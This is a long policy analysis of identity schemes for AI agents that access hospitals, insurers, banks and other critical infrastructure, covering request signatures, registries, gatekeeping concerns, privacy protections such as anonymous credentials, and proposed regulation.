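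The August ruling casts doubt on whether a hospital that wants agents to identify themselves can use the hacking laws against the developer of an agent in a patient's browser. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and a hospital could likewise add a rule about agents to its portal's terms. But it would then have to enforce that rule against its own patients, many of whom will not know what their browser sends.

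In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that websites need the power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks. But Goldman also expects websites to claim more of that power than they need, fears that people will unknowingly break the terms of sites they use every day, and sees no easy answer to this conflict.

### When identified agents get blocked

Amazon wants to exclude agents for both security and business reasons. When it blocked Meta's Muse on 20 September 2026, it complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Constantin reports that Amazon also objected to agents bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect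 a business's decision not to take part.

Amazon blocked Muse without an identifier. An identifier would have done little to help Muse, because Amazon had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the agent and Meta had refused. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks after the block, but nobody has shown that the two are connected.

Some websites will block agents without their owners having decided to. In *Your site, your rules* (2026), Cloudflare announced new default settings for domains that join its service from 15 September 2026. On pages with advertisements, the defaults block bots that Cloudflare classes as "Agent" or "Training" but allow search crawlers. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement suggests the owner meant the page for people. Cloudflare (2026) defines the "Agent" class as anything automated that acts for a person in real time, including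 the fetchers behind chatbots and agents that drive a browser. Site owners can choose to block agents everywhere, only on pages with advertisements, or nowhere. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, customers could opt out of the new defaults before they took effect.

Few hospital portals or payment services carry advertisements, so the defaults should have little direct effect on critical infrastructure. Their effect on agent developers may matter more. Rules against agents work best on agents that identify themselves, and Cloudflare missed most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' test. A developer who wants an agent to reach as many pages as possible therefore has a good reason to make it look like Chrome.

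This undermines premise 4. If signing leads to refusals, fewer developers will sign, and a missing signature will be weaker evidence of hostility. On the insurer's interface, a drop in signing from 95% to 80% would cut the hostile share of unsigned requests from 17% to under 5%. Infrastructure operators would do better to make signing worthwhile, for example by giving recognised agents higher rate limits or fewer interruptions. They also need a rule against excluding an identified agent merely because a competitor built it. Srinivasan wants competition authorities to watch for such exclusions, since operators can use a legitimate access control tool to shut out rivals.

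### Slowing, logging and limiting instead of refusing

A service can treat unsigned requests with more caution without blocking them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest logging them more closely and setting tighter rate limits. They cite no measurements of how well either works on unidentified agents, so the discussion below relies on reasoning and invented numbers.

Closer logging does the least harm because it blocks nobody, but staff have limited time to read the logs. An insurer can look through 600 unsigned requests a day, but a hospital can't look through 996,000, so on a public site the extra records are mainly useful after an attack.

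A rate limit has little effect on legitimate users if it is well above what they need. Suppose the insurer allows each unsigned sender ten requests a minute. A clinic's old billing program that files 300 claims over an eight-hour day sends fewer than one a minute, so the limit would not affect it. An attacker who wants to try 20,000 passwords from one address would need more than 33 hours. With 100 addresses, however, the attacker would need only 20 minutes, and attackers often have many more addresses than that. The insurer should therefore also limit failed logins per account, whatever address they come from.

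With limited access, unsigned visitors can use most of a service but not its most dangerous functions. An unsigned agent might look up the status of a claim but not change the bank account that receives the payment. On a website for people, the hospital would have to apply this limit to everyone, because it can't tell unsigned agents from patients. It could ask all visitors to confirm changes to payment details by phone. That protects the account from hostile agents, human thieves and honest agents that make mistakes, without needing an identifier.

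A server can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for the missing signature, as Meunier and Major's draft allows. An agent able to sign can then retry within a second. Older software will treat the reply as an error and stop, so a clinic with an old billing program would in effect be blocked. The insurer could start by only recording which requests it would have refused. The 500 legitimate ones would probably come from a few dozen customers with accounts, whom it could phone before enforcing the rule.

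Decoys avoid the problem of missing identifiers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues separately propose honeypots, fake systems designed to attract autonomous attackers. An insurer might set up an interface that appears to offer bulk downloads of patient records, without mentioning it anywhere a legitimate agent would look. Almost any request to it would be worth investigating, whether or not it is signed.

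Whether refusal is justified depends on how much harm a hostile request could do. Blocking all unsigned requests to the insurer's interface stops 100 hostile requests and refuses 500 legitimate ones, so it is justified only if an average hostile request does more than five times the harm of a wrongful refusal. That is plausible for a function that exports thousands of records, but doubtful for one that checks whether a claim has arrived. On the hospital's website, a hostile request would have to do almost 10,000 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. In control networks, a wrongful refusal may be more dangerous than a hostile request, because blocking a command can itself disrupt a physical process.

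The part of premise 5 about legitimate traffic therefore holds if operators refuse requests without an identifier only for sensitive functions on interfaces built for agents, but not if they apply the same rule to websites the public uses.

### Recognising unsigned agents by behaviour

The operator of a public site would learn more from a missing signature if it could first identify which visitors are agents. Behavioural fingerprinting is one way to do this. In experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, it recognised current agents almost perfectly once it had enough activity to analyse.

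An F1 score measured in a laboratory does not apply to a real site, because F1 depends on the mix of visitors. A hypothetical detector that recognises 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other visitors has an F1 score of 0.99 when tested on equal numbers of agents and people. On the hospital's website, it correctly flags 9,999 of the 10,100 requests from agents, but it also flags 9,899 of the 989,900 other requests. About half of its flags are therefore wrong, and its F1 score falls to 0.67.

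The hospital can use signatures to narrow the list by setting aside the 3,960 flagged requests that carry valid signatures from legitimate agents. Of the 15,938 that remain, 99 are hostile, or about one in 160. That is some 60 times the rate on the site as a whole, so a detector flag and a missing signature together are much stronger evidence of hostility than a missing signature alone. This is enough to justify closer logging but not refusal, since the hospital would turn away about 160 legitimate requests for every hostile one.

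A better detector would change this only if more agents also signed:

| Other visitors wrongly flagged | Legitimate agent requests signed | Hostile share of flagged, unsigned requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 6.3% |

All four figures depend on the assumption that hostile agents are as easy to recognise as honest ones. An attacker who disguised an agent would lower every figure.

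Watching a visitor for longer should reduce the errors. In *Everything we launched during Agents Week*, Jones, Samborski and Liao describe Cloudflare's approach as moving from judging risk once to continuous trust. A hospital could let an unsigned visitor read public pages while it gathers evidence, and ask for more proof only when the visitor tries to open a medical record. If the evidence points to one abusive account, the hospital can restrict that account without restricting other users of the same agent, as Cloudflare's hashed user ID allows. The telecom carrier that found an unfamiliar agent on its site in September 2026 similarly let the harmless traffic continue under monitoring.

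A detector will also probably misjudge some people more often than others. Someone who dictates text enters it in blocks, much as an agent does, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with 56 students, a group too small and too similar to show how often a detector would misjudge disabled or elderly patients. An error rate of 1% could mean that most patients are never flagged, while a few are flagged on every visit. A hospital that uses such a detector should give flagged visitors another way to verify themselves, such as a code sent by phone, and check who needs it repeatedly.

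## Who issues identifiers and what they reveal

A valid signature ties a request to an address such as agents.tokenridge.example. Someone must still confirm that the address belongs to a hospital, that no other agent uses the same identifier, and that the hospital has not withdrawn the agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a registry to do this. Whoever runs the registry gains some power to shut agents out, and the identifiers can reveal a lot about a hospital's staff, patients and suppliers. Premise 5 therefore depends on privacy as well as on how much legitimate traffic services refuse.

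### What a registry has to do

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want a registry to issue identifiers and keep them unique, so that no second agent can be Agent85CTQ and nobody can claim the name "tokenridge" before the hospital does. The registry would also set the rules for who may register and what they must prove, record whether each identifier is active or suspended, and revoke an identifier when its owner reports a theft.

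The registry also has to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Suppose the hospital revokes an identifier at 9:00 and the insurer LLMutual pays a fraudulent claim at 9:30. If the registry can quietly change the time of revocation to 10:00, the insurer escapes blame for not checking. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a common safeguard for logs, in which each record includes a hash of the record before it. If someone changes the 9:00 entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next record. The registry could still recompute every later record, so somebody outside it has to keep a copy of a recent hash.

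Web Bot Auth doesn't need a central registry because it relies on the domain name system, which already makes each address unique. Only one party at a time can hold tokenridge.example, and the hospital manages its own keys there. Because nobody sets rules for who can take part, LLMutual has to find out for itself which addresses belong to hospitals. An insurer that works with twenty hospitals can keep its own list, but a bank visited by thousands of unfamiliar agents will probably want a list that someone else maintains.

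### A list run by Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which has the best-known list, now describes a single programme for verified bots and the agents it used to list separately as signed agents. Its *Verified bots* sets two conditions. An agent must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published IP list with a stable User-Agent string, or reverse DNS. It must also behave well, which includes keeping to reasonable request rates and obeying robots.txt.

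Cloudflare used to review every application by hand. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, and in August 2026 the company announced automatic checks. Software looks for duplicates, checks whether the User-Agent pattern overlaps with one already listed, and confirms that the agent's method of identification works. Staff review the applications that fail. The checks Laxman lists cover only identity, because an agent's behaviour can't be observed until it is running.

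Cloudflare can remove an agent if an attacker takes over its IP addresses, if its operator leaves security flaws unpatched, or if its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose. It may also remove every agent an organisation runs if that organisation breaks the rules repeatedly. This discourages a company from following the rules with one agent while breaking them with another. But a hospital that rents its agent from a large vendor could have that agent removed because the vendor broke the rules elsewhere.

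### A list anyone can publish

A registry can also be a plain text file. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a draft from staff at Cloudflare and Amazon, define it as a list of web addresses, each leading to a description of one agent. LLMutual's list might begin like this:

```
# Hospitals under contract
https://agents.tokenridge.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
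https://agents.northgate.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

The description, called a Signature Agent Card, can give the agent's name, contact address, purpose, expected request rate and where to find its keys. The operator fills in the fields itself, and nearly all of them are optional.

Anyone can host such a list on a public file server or, as Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) suggests, send it as an email attachment. A site can import several lists, much as sites already share lists of IP addresses to block. A curator can require a login to keep a list confidential. A curator who removes an entry can send a signed notice to subscribers, who then confirm the removal by fetching the list again.

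Removing an agent's entry from a list does not disable the agent's key, so a site that uses a different list, or none, will go on accepting the signature. An entry also proves little, because a curator may check every applicant carefully or not at all.

### Existing authorities and sector registries

Hospitals already deal with domain registrars, which sell names and record who controls them, and certificate authorities, which issue the certificates that browsers check on encrypted websites. Agent identifiers built on these systems would need few new institutions. People who run their own agents could also take part if registration were easy enough. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates, as a model. However, an ordinary registrar checks that a customer has paid for a name but does not check whether the customer is a hospital.

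*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a system modelled on domain names. A governing body would set policy, registry operators would keep the databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Where possible, each identity would depend on a security chip or similar device, and one device could support at most one identity in a given part of the system. An attacker who wanted 2,000 top-tier identities would therefore need 2,000 devices, whereas 2,000 subdomains cost almost nothing. Agents without such hardware could still register, but only at the lowest level of trust. The draft expired in October 2026. Drake works at 1id.com, which the draft names as an issuer of identities, so the company could profit if the proposal were adopted.

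Mittelsteadt and colleagues raise the possibility of a registry run by a sector or a government for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. A health regulator, unlike a domain registrar, already knows which hospitals are licensed. But such a registry fits consumer agents badly, because a patient's personal agent may visit a hospital, a bank and a tax office without belonging to any of their sectors.

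| Design | Who can refuse entry | Who can revoke | What one break-in could expose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's list | Cloudflare | Cloudflare, for one agent or a whole organisation | Every site that relies on the list | Cloudflare and, indirectly, its customers |
| Open lists | Each curator, for its own list | The curator removes the entry, and the operator removes the key | Sites that import the altered list | Whoever maintains the list |
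| Domain names and certificates | Registrars and certificate authorities, though they rarely refuse | The same authorities, and the operator for its keys | One registrar's customers, or potentially any website if the intruder controls a certificate authority | Mostly the agent's operator |
| Sector or government registry | The regulator or its contractor | The regulator, or the operator on request | Every registered agent in the sector | Taxpayers or the sector |

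A break-in at the registry does the most damage if the registry signs on its members' behalf, as Microsoft did for its customers. If the registry lists only addresses, an intruder can add a fake hospital or delete a real one but can't sign as Tokenridge General.

For organisations that already have a regulator, combining the designs seems best. The health regulator could publish a list of licensed hospitals' addresses in the open format, and the hospitals could keep their keys on their own domains. An insurer could add agents the regulator had missed, so no single curator would decide which agents are recognised. The regulator would still have to correct mistakes quickly, because insurers across the sector might refuse claims from a hospital it had deleted by accident.

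### The gatekeeping objection

In August 2025, Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomed request signatures but objected to how Cloudflare uses them to mark agents as trusted. To get an agent onto Cloudflare's list, operators have to apply, meet its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. Agent Community accepts that this keeps the list reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but argues that if one company issues the most widely accepted sign of good standing, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage and the company gains protection from competitors.

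An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare had to be able to find them in sampled data. A clinic's claims agent that sends one insurer 300 requests a day would have failed both requirements, however well it behaved. Cloudflare's current description of the programme mentions no minimum.

Cloudflare replies that no one has to go through it. Galilee, Papper and Galloni say in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that anyone can implement the standards it builds on, that site owners choose their own identity providers, and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". Laxman adds that each site owner ultimately decides which traffic to allow. The open list format, which Cloudflare helped write, supports this reply because it lets sites use other people's lists.

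The reply is correct about the protocol but understates the effect of defaults. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and blocks non-verified bots by default, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). Many site owners will never change the setting, so a small developer whom Cloudflare rejects would have to persuade them one at a time to allow its bot. Verified status no longer guarantees entry, because a bot's category now determines whether it gets in, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*.

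Cloudflare also competes with some of the operators it judges. It rents out a cloud browser that agents use, and lists that browser as a verified service in its own directory. Galilee and colleagues say that the company's products get no privileged path, but an outside body would be better placed to confirm this.

The objection matters less between organisations that have a contract. LLMutual can write a rule that admits Tokenridge's agent even if Cloudflare has not listed it. The objection matters more for a patient portal, because the hospital does not know most of the agents its patients choose.

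### Formats that do not work together

Even an agent that every registry accepts may have a credential that some services can't read. The hospital's claims agent could appear in LLMutual's logs under four different names:

| Format | Possible name in the log |
|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | https://agents.tokenridge.example |
| OIDC-A | Agent85CTQ, issued by https://idp.example |
| SAIP | tokenridge.claims.17 |
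| Drake's registry | urn:aid:example.tokenridge:agent85ctq |

Searching for one name would miss the other three. MCP-I, another format, adds identity to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects language models to outside tools. Few MCP servers seem to check identity in any format. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 of them in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks. Sharif's company sells AI security, but a moderate bias would hardly change such a lopsided result.

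Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that without a common standard, an infrastructure operator must either build software to interpret every format or accept that it can't read some agents' identifiers. A large insurer could build software that converts each credential into an internal record with the same fields: the issuer, the operator, the agent instance, its current status, and which of these the server had verified. If a format doesn't supply a field, the software should leave it blank. For example, it must not put a Web Bot Auth address that covers fifty agents into the field for a single instance.

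The insurer would also need to know when two names refer to the same agent. It could accept a signed statement from the hospital that lists both, but it shouldn't guess from similar spelling, because an attacker can choose a similar name.

Supporting several formats also creates a security problem, because an attacker will use whichever is easiest to fake. LLMutual should set a minimum standard of proof for each function, whatever format the agent uses. It might accept any verified operator for a status check, but require a fresh signature and a registry check before changing a bank account.

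A small water company can't do all this. It could pay a filtering company to do the conversion, which would increase that company's influence, or support one format and treat agents that use other formats as unidentified. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want infrastructure operators to settle on a common baseline with standards bodies instead of waiting for AI companies to agree. There are some signs of convergence. Guerreiro and colleagues reuse a metadata document that OAuth clients can already publish, and Drake's registrars would issue ordinary OpenID Connect tokens.

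### What the metadata gives away

A common format would make identifiers easier for everyone to read, including people who should not see their contents. The sample token for the hospital's helper agent names Angela Smith, identifies the claim, and gives the time she authorised the work. A year of such tokens would show an insurer when Smith works and which cases she handles.

Patients are more exposed when they use their own agents. If a token names the patient as principal, every service the agent contacts learns who is asking. Leaving out the name may not be enough, because a request from an agent registered to a fertility clinic or an addiction service reveals something about the person concerned even if the token contains only the clinic's address. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing sites information about the end user behind a shared agent, so that a site can apply its rules to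 the responsible person. This would help sites deal with the password guesser hidden among an operator's honest customers, but it would also expose those customers unless Cloudflare limits what it forwards.

Delegation chains reveal business relationships. If an insurer receives a request whose chain runs from a hospital to a billing firm to a helper agent on another company's model, it learns who the hospital's suppliers are. It can also estimate how much work each supplier does from the number of requests at each step. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect companies to withhold such details or avoid identifiers altogether if they have to disclose product designs and internal processes. An attacker who obtained the same records could look for the supplier with the weakest security.

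The registry can also infer how often the hospital and the insurer do business if LLMutual asks it about Agent85CTQ before every claim. Guerreiro and colleagues advise registries to treat their access logs as sensitive, but the general privacy section of their June 2026 draft still reads "TODO". Downloading a whole list once an hour reveals much less than asking about one agent at a time, though a revocation could take up to an hour to reach the insurer.

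Chan and colleagues worry that attackers could steal the database that links an agent's identifier to a user's account, or that a government could force the company to hand it over. They also expect pressure to add more information over time. If a pattern of use correlates with fraud, services will want to record it, and they may refuse the agents of people who show that pattern for innocent reasons.

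### Forensic records and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes a person's name and an identifier for one patient's agent. An identifier for a claims agent that serves a whole hospital may not be personal data by itself, but it can become personal data when it is recorded with a patient's claim number.

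Investigators want more data kept than minimisation allows, because they don't know in advance which records they will need or, as in the Microsoft case, how far back an intrusion goes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping detailed identity data for forensics may conflict directly with the GDPR. They suggest tying retention to specific purposes and, if necessary, clarifying the law.

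The insurer can avoid much of the conflict by keeping less data about people and more about agents. For a year, LLMutual could keep the time, the operator's address, the agent's identifier, the function it used and the result of the check. It could delete staff names and free-text descriptions after 30 days, or never collect them. The hospital would keep the record linking Agent85CTQ to Smith, and the insurer would ask for it only after an incident. The insurer's data would be enough to detect a hijacked agent and call its operator. However, the insurer would depend on the hospital's logs to find out who had authorised the agent, and an intruder at the hospital might have altered them.

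### Following one agent across services

A lasting identifier can reveal a person's habits without containing any personal details. Suppose a patient's agent shows the identifier P731 to a pharmacy, a cancer clinic and a bank. None of them needs the others' records, but if they compare logs, or someone steals the logs, P731 links the prescription to the diagnosis and the loan application. If the bank knows the patient's name, the whole history can be linked to that name.

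Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which track people across websites. They note that an agent active for a long time could reveal much about its user's preferences, and that advertisers and political campaigns might then try to influence the agent itself. Drake's proposal would carry the highest risk of tracking because its identities are permanent and a reputation follows an agent forever, which is also why it appeals to defenders.

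Tracking is a much smaller problem when many people share one identifier. A signature from ChatGPT's cloud browser shows that one of its many users sent the request, but not which one. Amazon plans to give individual AgentCore customers their own keys, which Cloudflare says do not identify individual users. But if a customer is one person, the key could still be used to track that person.

One compromise is to give the agent a different lasting identifier at each service, as OpenID Connect already allows for people who log in. The pharmacy would always see the agent as P731, the clinic as K208 and the bank as T594. Each service could still learn what is normal for that agent and notice a sudden change. They could not link their records without the issuer, which would keep the table connecting the three identifiers. This would slow defenders down, because the bank could not tell which agent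 a warning about K208 referred to until the issuer translated the identifier.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

A zero-knowledge proof can hide more than this, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, an agent proves it has authority for financial transactions without revealing which organisation gave it that authority.

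Suppose only licensed hospitals may use a regional service that lists which pharmacies hold a scarce drug. A hospital's queries would reveal how short of the drug it is, so its agent wants to prove that it belongs to a licensed hospital without saying which. In this example, there are only two licensed hospitals, Tokenridge and Northgate. As with Ed25519 signatures, each has a private number, *a*₁ or *a*₂, and a public key, *A*₁ = *a*₁*B* or *A*₂ = *a*₂*B*.

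Proving ownership of a single key takes three messages. Tokenridge's agent picks a secret random number *r* and sends *R* = *rB*. The service replies with a random number *c*. The agent returns *s* = *r* + *ca*₁, and the service checks that *sB* = *R* + *cA*₁. An impostor who knew *c* in advance could choose *s* first and compute *R* = *sB* − *cA*₁, which would satisfy the check without the private number *a*₁. The service prevents this by waiting for *R* before it chooses *c*.

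The proof for two hospitals uses this trick on purpose:

1. The agent fakes Northgate's half. It picks *c*₂ and *s*₂ at random and computes *R*₂ = *s*₂*B* − *c*₂*A*₂. For its own half it picks *r*₁ and computes *R*₁ = *r*₁*B*.
2. It sends *R*₁ and *R*₂, and the service replies with a random number *c*.
3. The agent sets *c*₁ = *c* − *c*₂, computes *s*₁ = *r*₁ + *c*₁*a*₁, and sends *c*₁, *c*₂, *s*₁ and *s*₂.
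4. The service checks that *c*₁ + *c*₂ = *c* and that the equation holds for each hospital's key.

The agent can choose one of the two numbers *c*₁ and *c*₂ in advance, but not both, because they have to add up to a number that the service picks later. The agent must therefore know at least one of the private keys. Both halves look equally random, so the service can't tell which one the agent faked. With 200 hospitals this version needs 200 equations, though cryptographers have found much shorter proofs.

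Such a proof would be of little use for filing an insurance claim, because the insurer has to know whom to pay. It suits services that only need to check whether a visitor is entitled to enter.

Anonymous credentials apply the same idea to repeated use. An issuer checks the agent once and gives it a credential that the agent can show a limited number of times. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* explains that neither the issuer nor the sites can track the credential's use, and that a credential can hide which of several trusted issuers supplied it. In one such design, each time the agent shows the credential, it includes a tag computed from the credential's secret and a counter. Tags from different counts look unrelated, but reusing a count at the same site produces the same tag, so the site can reject the repeat.

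### What anonymity costs a defender

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply these credentials to automated web traffic so that a site can separate wanted from unwanted visitors without tying a request to a particular sender. They acknowledge in the April version of the draft that the site then can't keep a list of agents to admit or ban, or audit how any one bot behaves.

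That rules out most of the uses that Mittelsteadt and colleagues have in mind. The insurer could no longer compare a hijacked claims agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. The insurer could only monitor its own total traffic, where the extra requests would not stand out. It would also have no operator to call and no identifier to send to other insurers.

Limiting the number of requests each credential allows would recover part of the loss. If an agent that normally makes 300 requests a day had a credential good for 400, a hijacker who wanted 3,000 would be stopped after 400. The service could enforce this limit without knowing whose agent it was. But the limit would not stop a hijacker who needs only one patient's file, or one who controls a hundred agents.

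Defenders could still link some incidents privately if agents kept a lasting identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe protocols that would let a central body see when several incident reports involve the same agent, without learning which organisations filed them. In a simple version, the reporting organisations would replace each identifier with a hash made using a shared secret key, and send it through a relay that removed their names. Two reports about Agent85CTQ would then contain the same string. This method can't link reports about agents whose credentials look different at every visit.

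Versions of anonymous tokens have been in use for years, though for a different purpose. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022, and Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says their use has shown that rate limits work for sites. Cloudflare has used Privacy Pass, the protocol behind Apple's tokens, since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). With Apple's tokens, the device maker vouches for the visitor's hardware, but the tokens don't show that an agent works for a licensed hospital.

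The newer Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) were still a proposal with no live implementation in June 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Cloudflare, Chrome, Edge, and Firefox Are Building a Way to Kill CAPTCHAs*. They also revive the argument about gatekeepers. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that security researchers, archivists and users of the Tor anonymity network may have no issuer to vouch for them. It also predicts that people will farm tokens and pass them to abusers, and that tying tokens to approved hardware, the obvious remedy, would return control to device makers. Mozilla shares the worry about hardware and wants any site to be able to vouch for users and other sites to decide whom to trust.

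A hospital or bank can't yet buy a tested system that hides an agent's identity and still lets defenders link incidents involving that agent, but it can limit what it collects. The privacy half of premise 5 is fairly safe to assume for agents that work for organisations, provided their identifiers name the operator and the instance and leave out staff and patients. For personal agents, it holds only if services accept a separate identifier at each site, or none for low-risk tasks such as looking up opening hours. Services would then lose some ability to trace attacks from one service to the next.

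## Requiring identifiers in critical infrastructure

Premise 1 is that enough of the agents that reach critical infrastructure will carry identifiers. Few do today, and the privacy risks give hospitals and banks a reason to hesitate. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be slow, so they want governments to require identifiers, subsidise them, or both. Requiring identifiers looks workable where two regulated organisations exchange claims or payments, but much harder where members of the public choose the agents. Pumps and power lines need a different design.

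### Both sides have to adopt

An identifier produces a useful record only if the agent's operator issues it and the service can read it. Suppose agents sign their requests in 30% of visits to insurers, and 20% of insurers can check signatures. If the two are unrelated, only 6% of visits leave a verified record. Neither side gains much by going first, because most insurers would ignore the signatures, and an insurer that buys the software to check them would find most visits unsigned.

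A rule requiring every insurer to check signatures would raise the share from 6% to 30% even if no more agents signed. It would also give agent operators a reason to sign. Regulators can enforce such a rule because they know who the insurers are, but they often don't know who runs the agents.

A rule to refuse every agent without an identifier is much harder to follow than a rule to check identifiers, because the operator of a public website can't tell which unsigned visitors are agents. Regulators should therefore treat checking and refusing as separate duties.

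### Three reasons for starting here

Some of these sectors are beginning to use agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to finance companies testing payments by agents, governments testing agents for dealing with citizens, and hospitals that may soon use agents for claims. But most of this evidence concerns pilots and forecasts, and a rule written before there is much traffic could fix the wrong format in law. Waiting is also risky, since large companies may meanwhile build systems that don't work together. A rule could reduce both risks by listing what a service must be able to verify, such as the operator and the credential's status, and leaving the format to standards bodies.

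Attacks on these sectors also do unusual harm. More than half of ransomware attacks in 2025 hit critical infrastructure, according to figures that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite. They also cite a 2026 study that linked ransomware attacks on hospitals to a 34–38% relative increase in deaths among patients there. If 30 in 1,000 patients would normally die in hospital, that increase would mean 10 or 11 more deaths.

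Harm on this scale justifies spending more on defence, but not necessarily on identifiers. Ransomware gangs are unlikely to label their agents, and a hospital with a small budget might do better to spend it on stronger logins and tested backups. Over-blocking is also more dangerous in critical infrastructure, because a hospital that wrongly refuses a prescription request can harm a patient.

The third reason is that critical infrastructure sectors are large enough to put pressure on their suppliers, and many already have regulators. An insurer can require hospitals and billing firms to sign their agents' requests, because they depend on it for payment. But a hospital has far less influence over Meta, whose Muse would lose few users if it stopped working on one patient portal.

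Regulators' powers also vary. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during routine inspections. It withdrew the instruction that October, after several states and water industry groups challenged it in court. Many water companies would also struggle to pay for new logging systems and the staff to use them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest grants, direct payments or tax credits for such operators.

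### Four recommendations

Mittelsteadt and colleagues make four recommendations:

1. Governments, standards bodies, agent companies and infrastructure operators should agree on compatible identifier formats before incompatible ones become entrenched.
2. Governments should require or subsidise adoption in critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance.
3. Governments should prepare organisations that can compare identifiers from many victims' logs.
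4. Governments and research funders should pay for work on privacy and attestation.

The second recommendation depends heavily on the first, because requiring identifiers before there is a common format could lead insurers to turn away compliant hospitals.

For the third, Mittelsteadt and colleagues would start with existing bodies, such as each sector's information sharing and analysis centre and the national cyber agencies. They also propose an international Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would gather warning signs from model developers, cloud companies and other businesses that host agents. If one agent probes a hospital and then a bank, the health and finance centres may each receive a single unremarkable report, but the cloud company that hosts the agent could connect the two.

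Faster sharing would also spread mistakes faster. Suppose LLMutual wrongly reports Agent85CTQ as hijacked and thirty other insurers block it automatically. Tokenridge General's claims would stop everywhere, even though nobody had hijacked the agent. An attacker could cause the same disruption by filing a false report.

A warning should therefore include the identifier, the result of the signature check, the behaviour that caused concern, and an expiry time. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the warning. Other insurers could watch the agent more closely, and block it only if they saw similar behaviour in their own logs or confirmed the problem with the hospital.

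### Finance: customer checks and card payments

US rules already require banks to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from anyone who opens an account, and to verify the person's identity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending these rules so that a bank also verifies the link between an agent and the person responsible for it.

This would work well for an agent that a customer registers with the bank. The bank has already identified the customer, so it would only have to record who runs the agent and what the customer allows it to do. But the bank checks identity mainly when the account opens, and an agent identifier has to accompany every request, so the bank would still need a signature or token to recognise the agent later.

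Registration does not help if the customer gives the agent a password, which is common according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials tied to the agents' users. NIST expects password sharing to continue unless the secure method is also the easy one. A bank could, for example, let customers connect an agent in its app with a few taps.

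Card payments are much further along. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. The developer of a shopping agent registers it with Visa or Mastercard, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. The agent then signs its requests to shops. Each signature includes a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is optional in Web Bot Auth.

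The shop can rely on Cloudflare to check these signatures, so it doesn't have to change its own infrastructure. Unlike ordinary Web Bot Auth, both schemes also let the shop link the agent to a consumer.

Anyone with a domain can use Web Bot Auth, but Visa and Mastercard decide which agents can join their schemes. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a shop can tell from the signature that Visa has approved the agent. This solves the problem of unknown addresses by giving Visa control over which ones are approved.

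Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, described the market as in its "early days", with purchase volumes rising each week but not yet significant.

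These card schemes have spread without a government mandate because shops make sales and the agents' developers get access to the shops. A hospital earns nothing extra when a patient's agent signs its requests, so the success of the card schemes is weak evidence that hospitals and their patients' agents would adopt identifiers voluntarily.

Even the card networks have more to do before their schemes work together. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* describes a joint project on "Know-Your-Agent" rules, modelled on a framework from a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. The companies plan to share certification requirements and link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. Each network will still run its own checks and make its own decisions, so one may reject an agent that another has approved.

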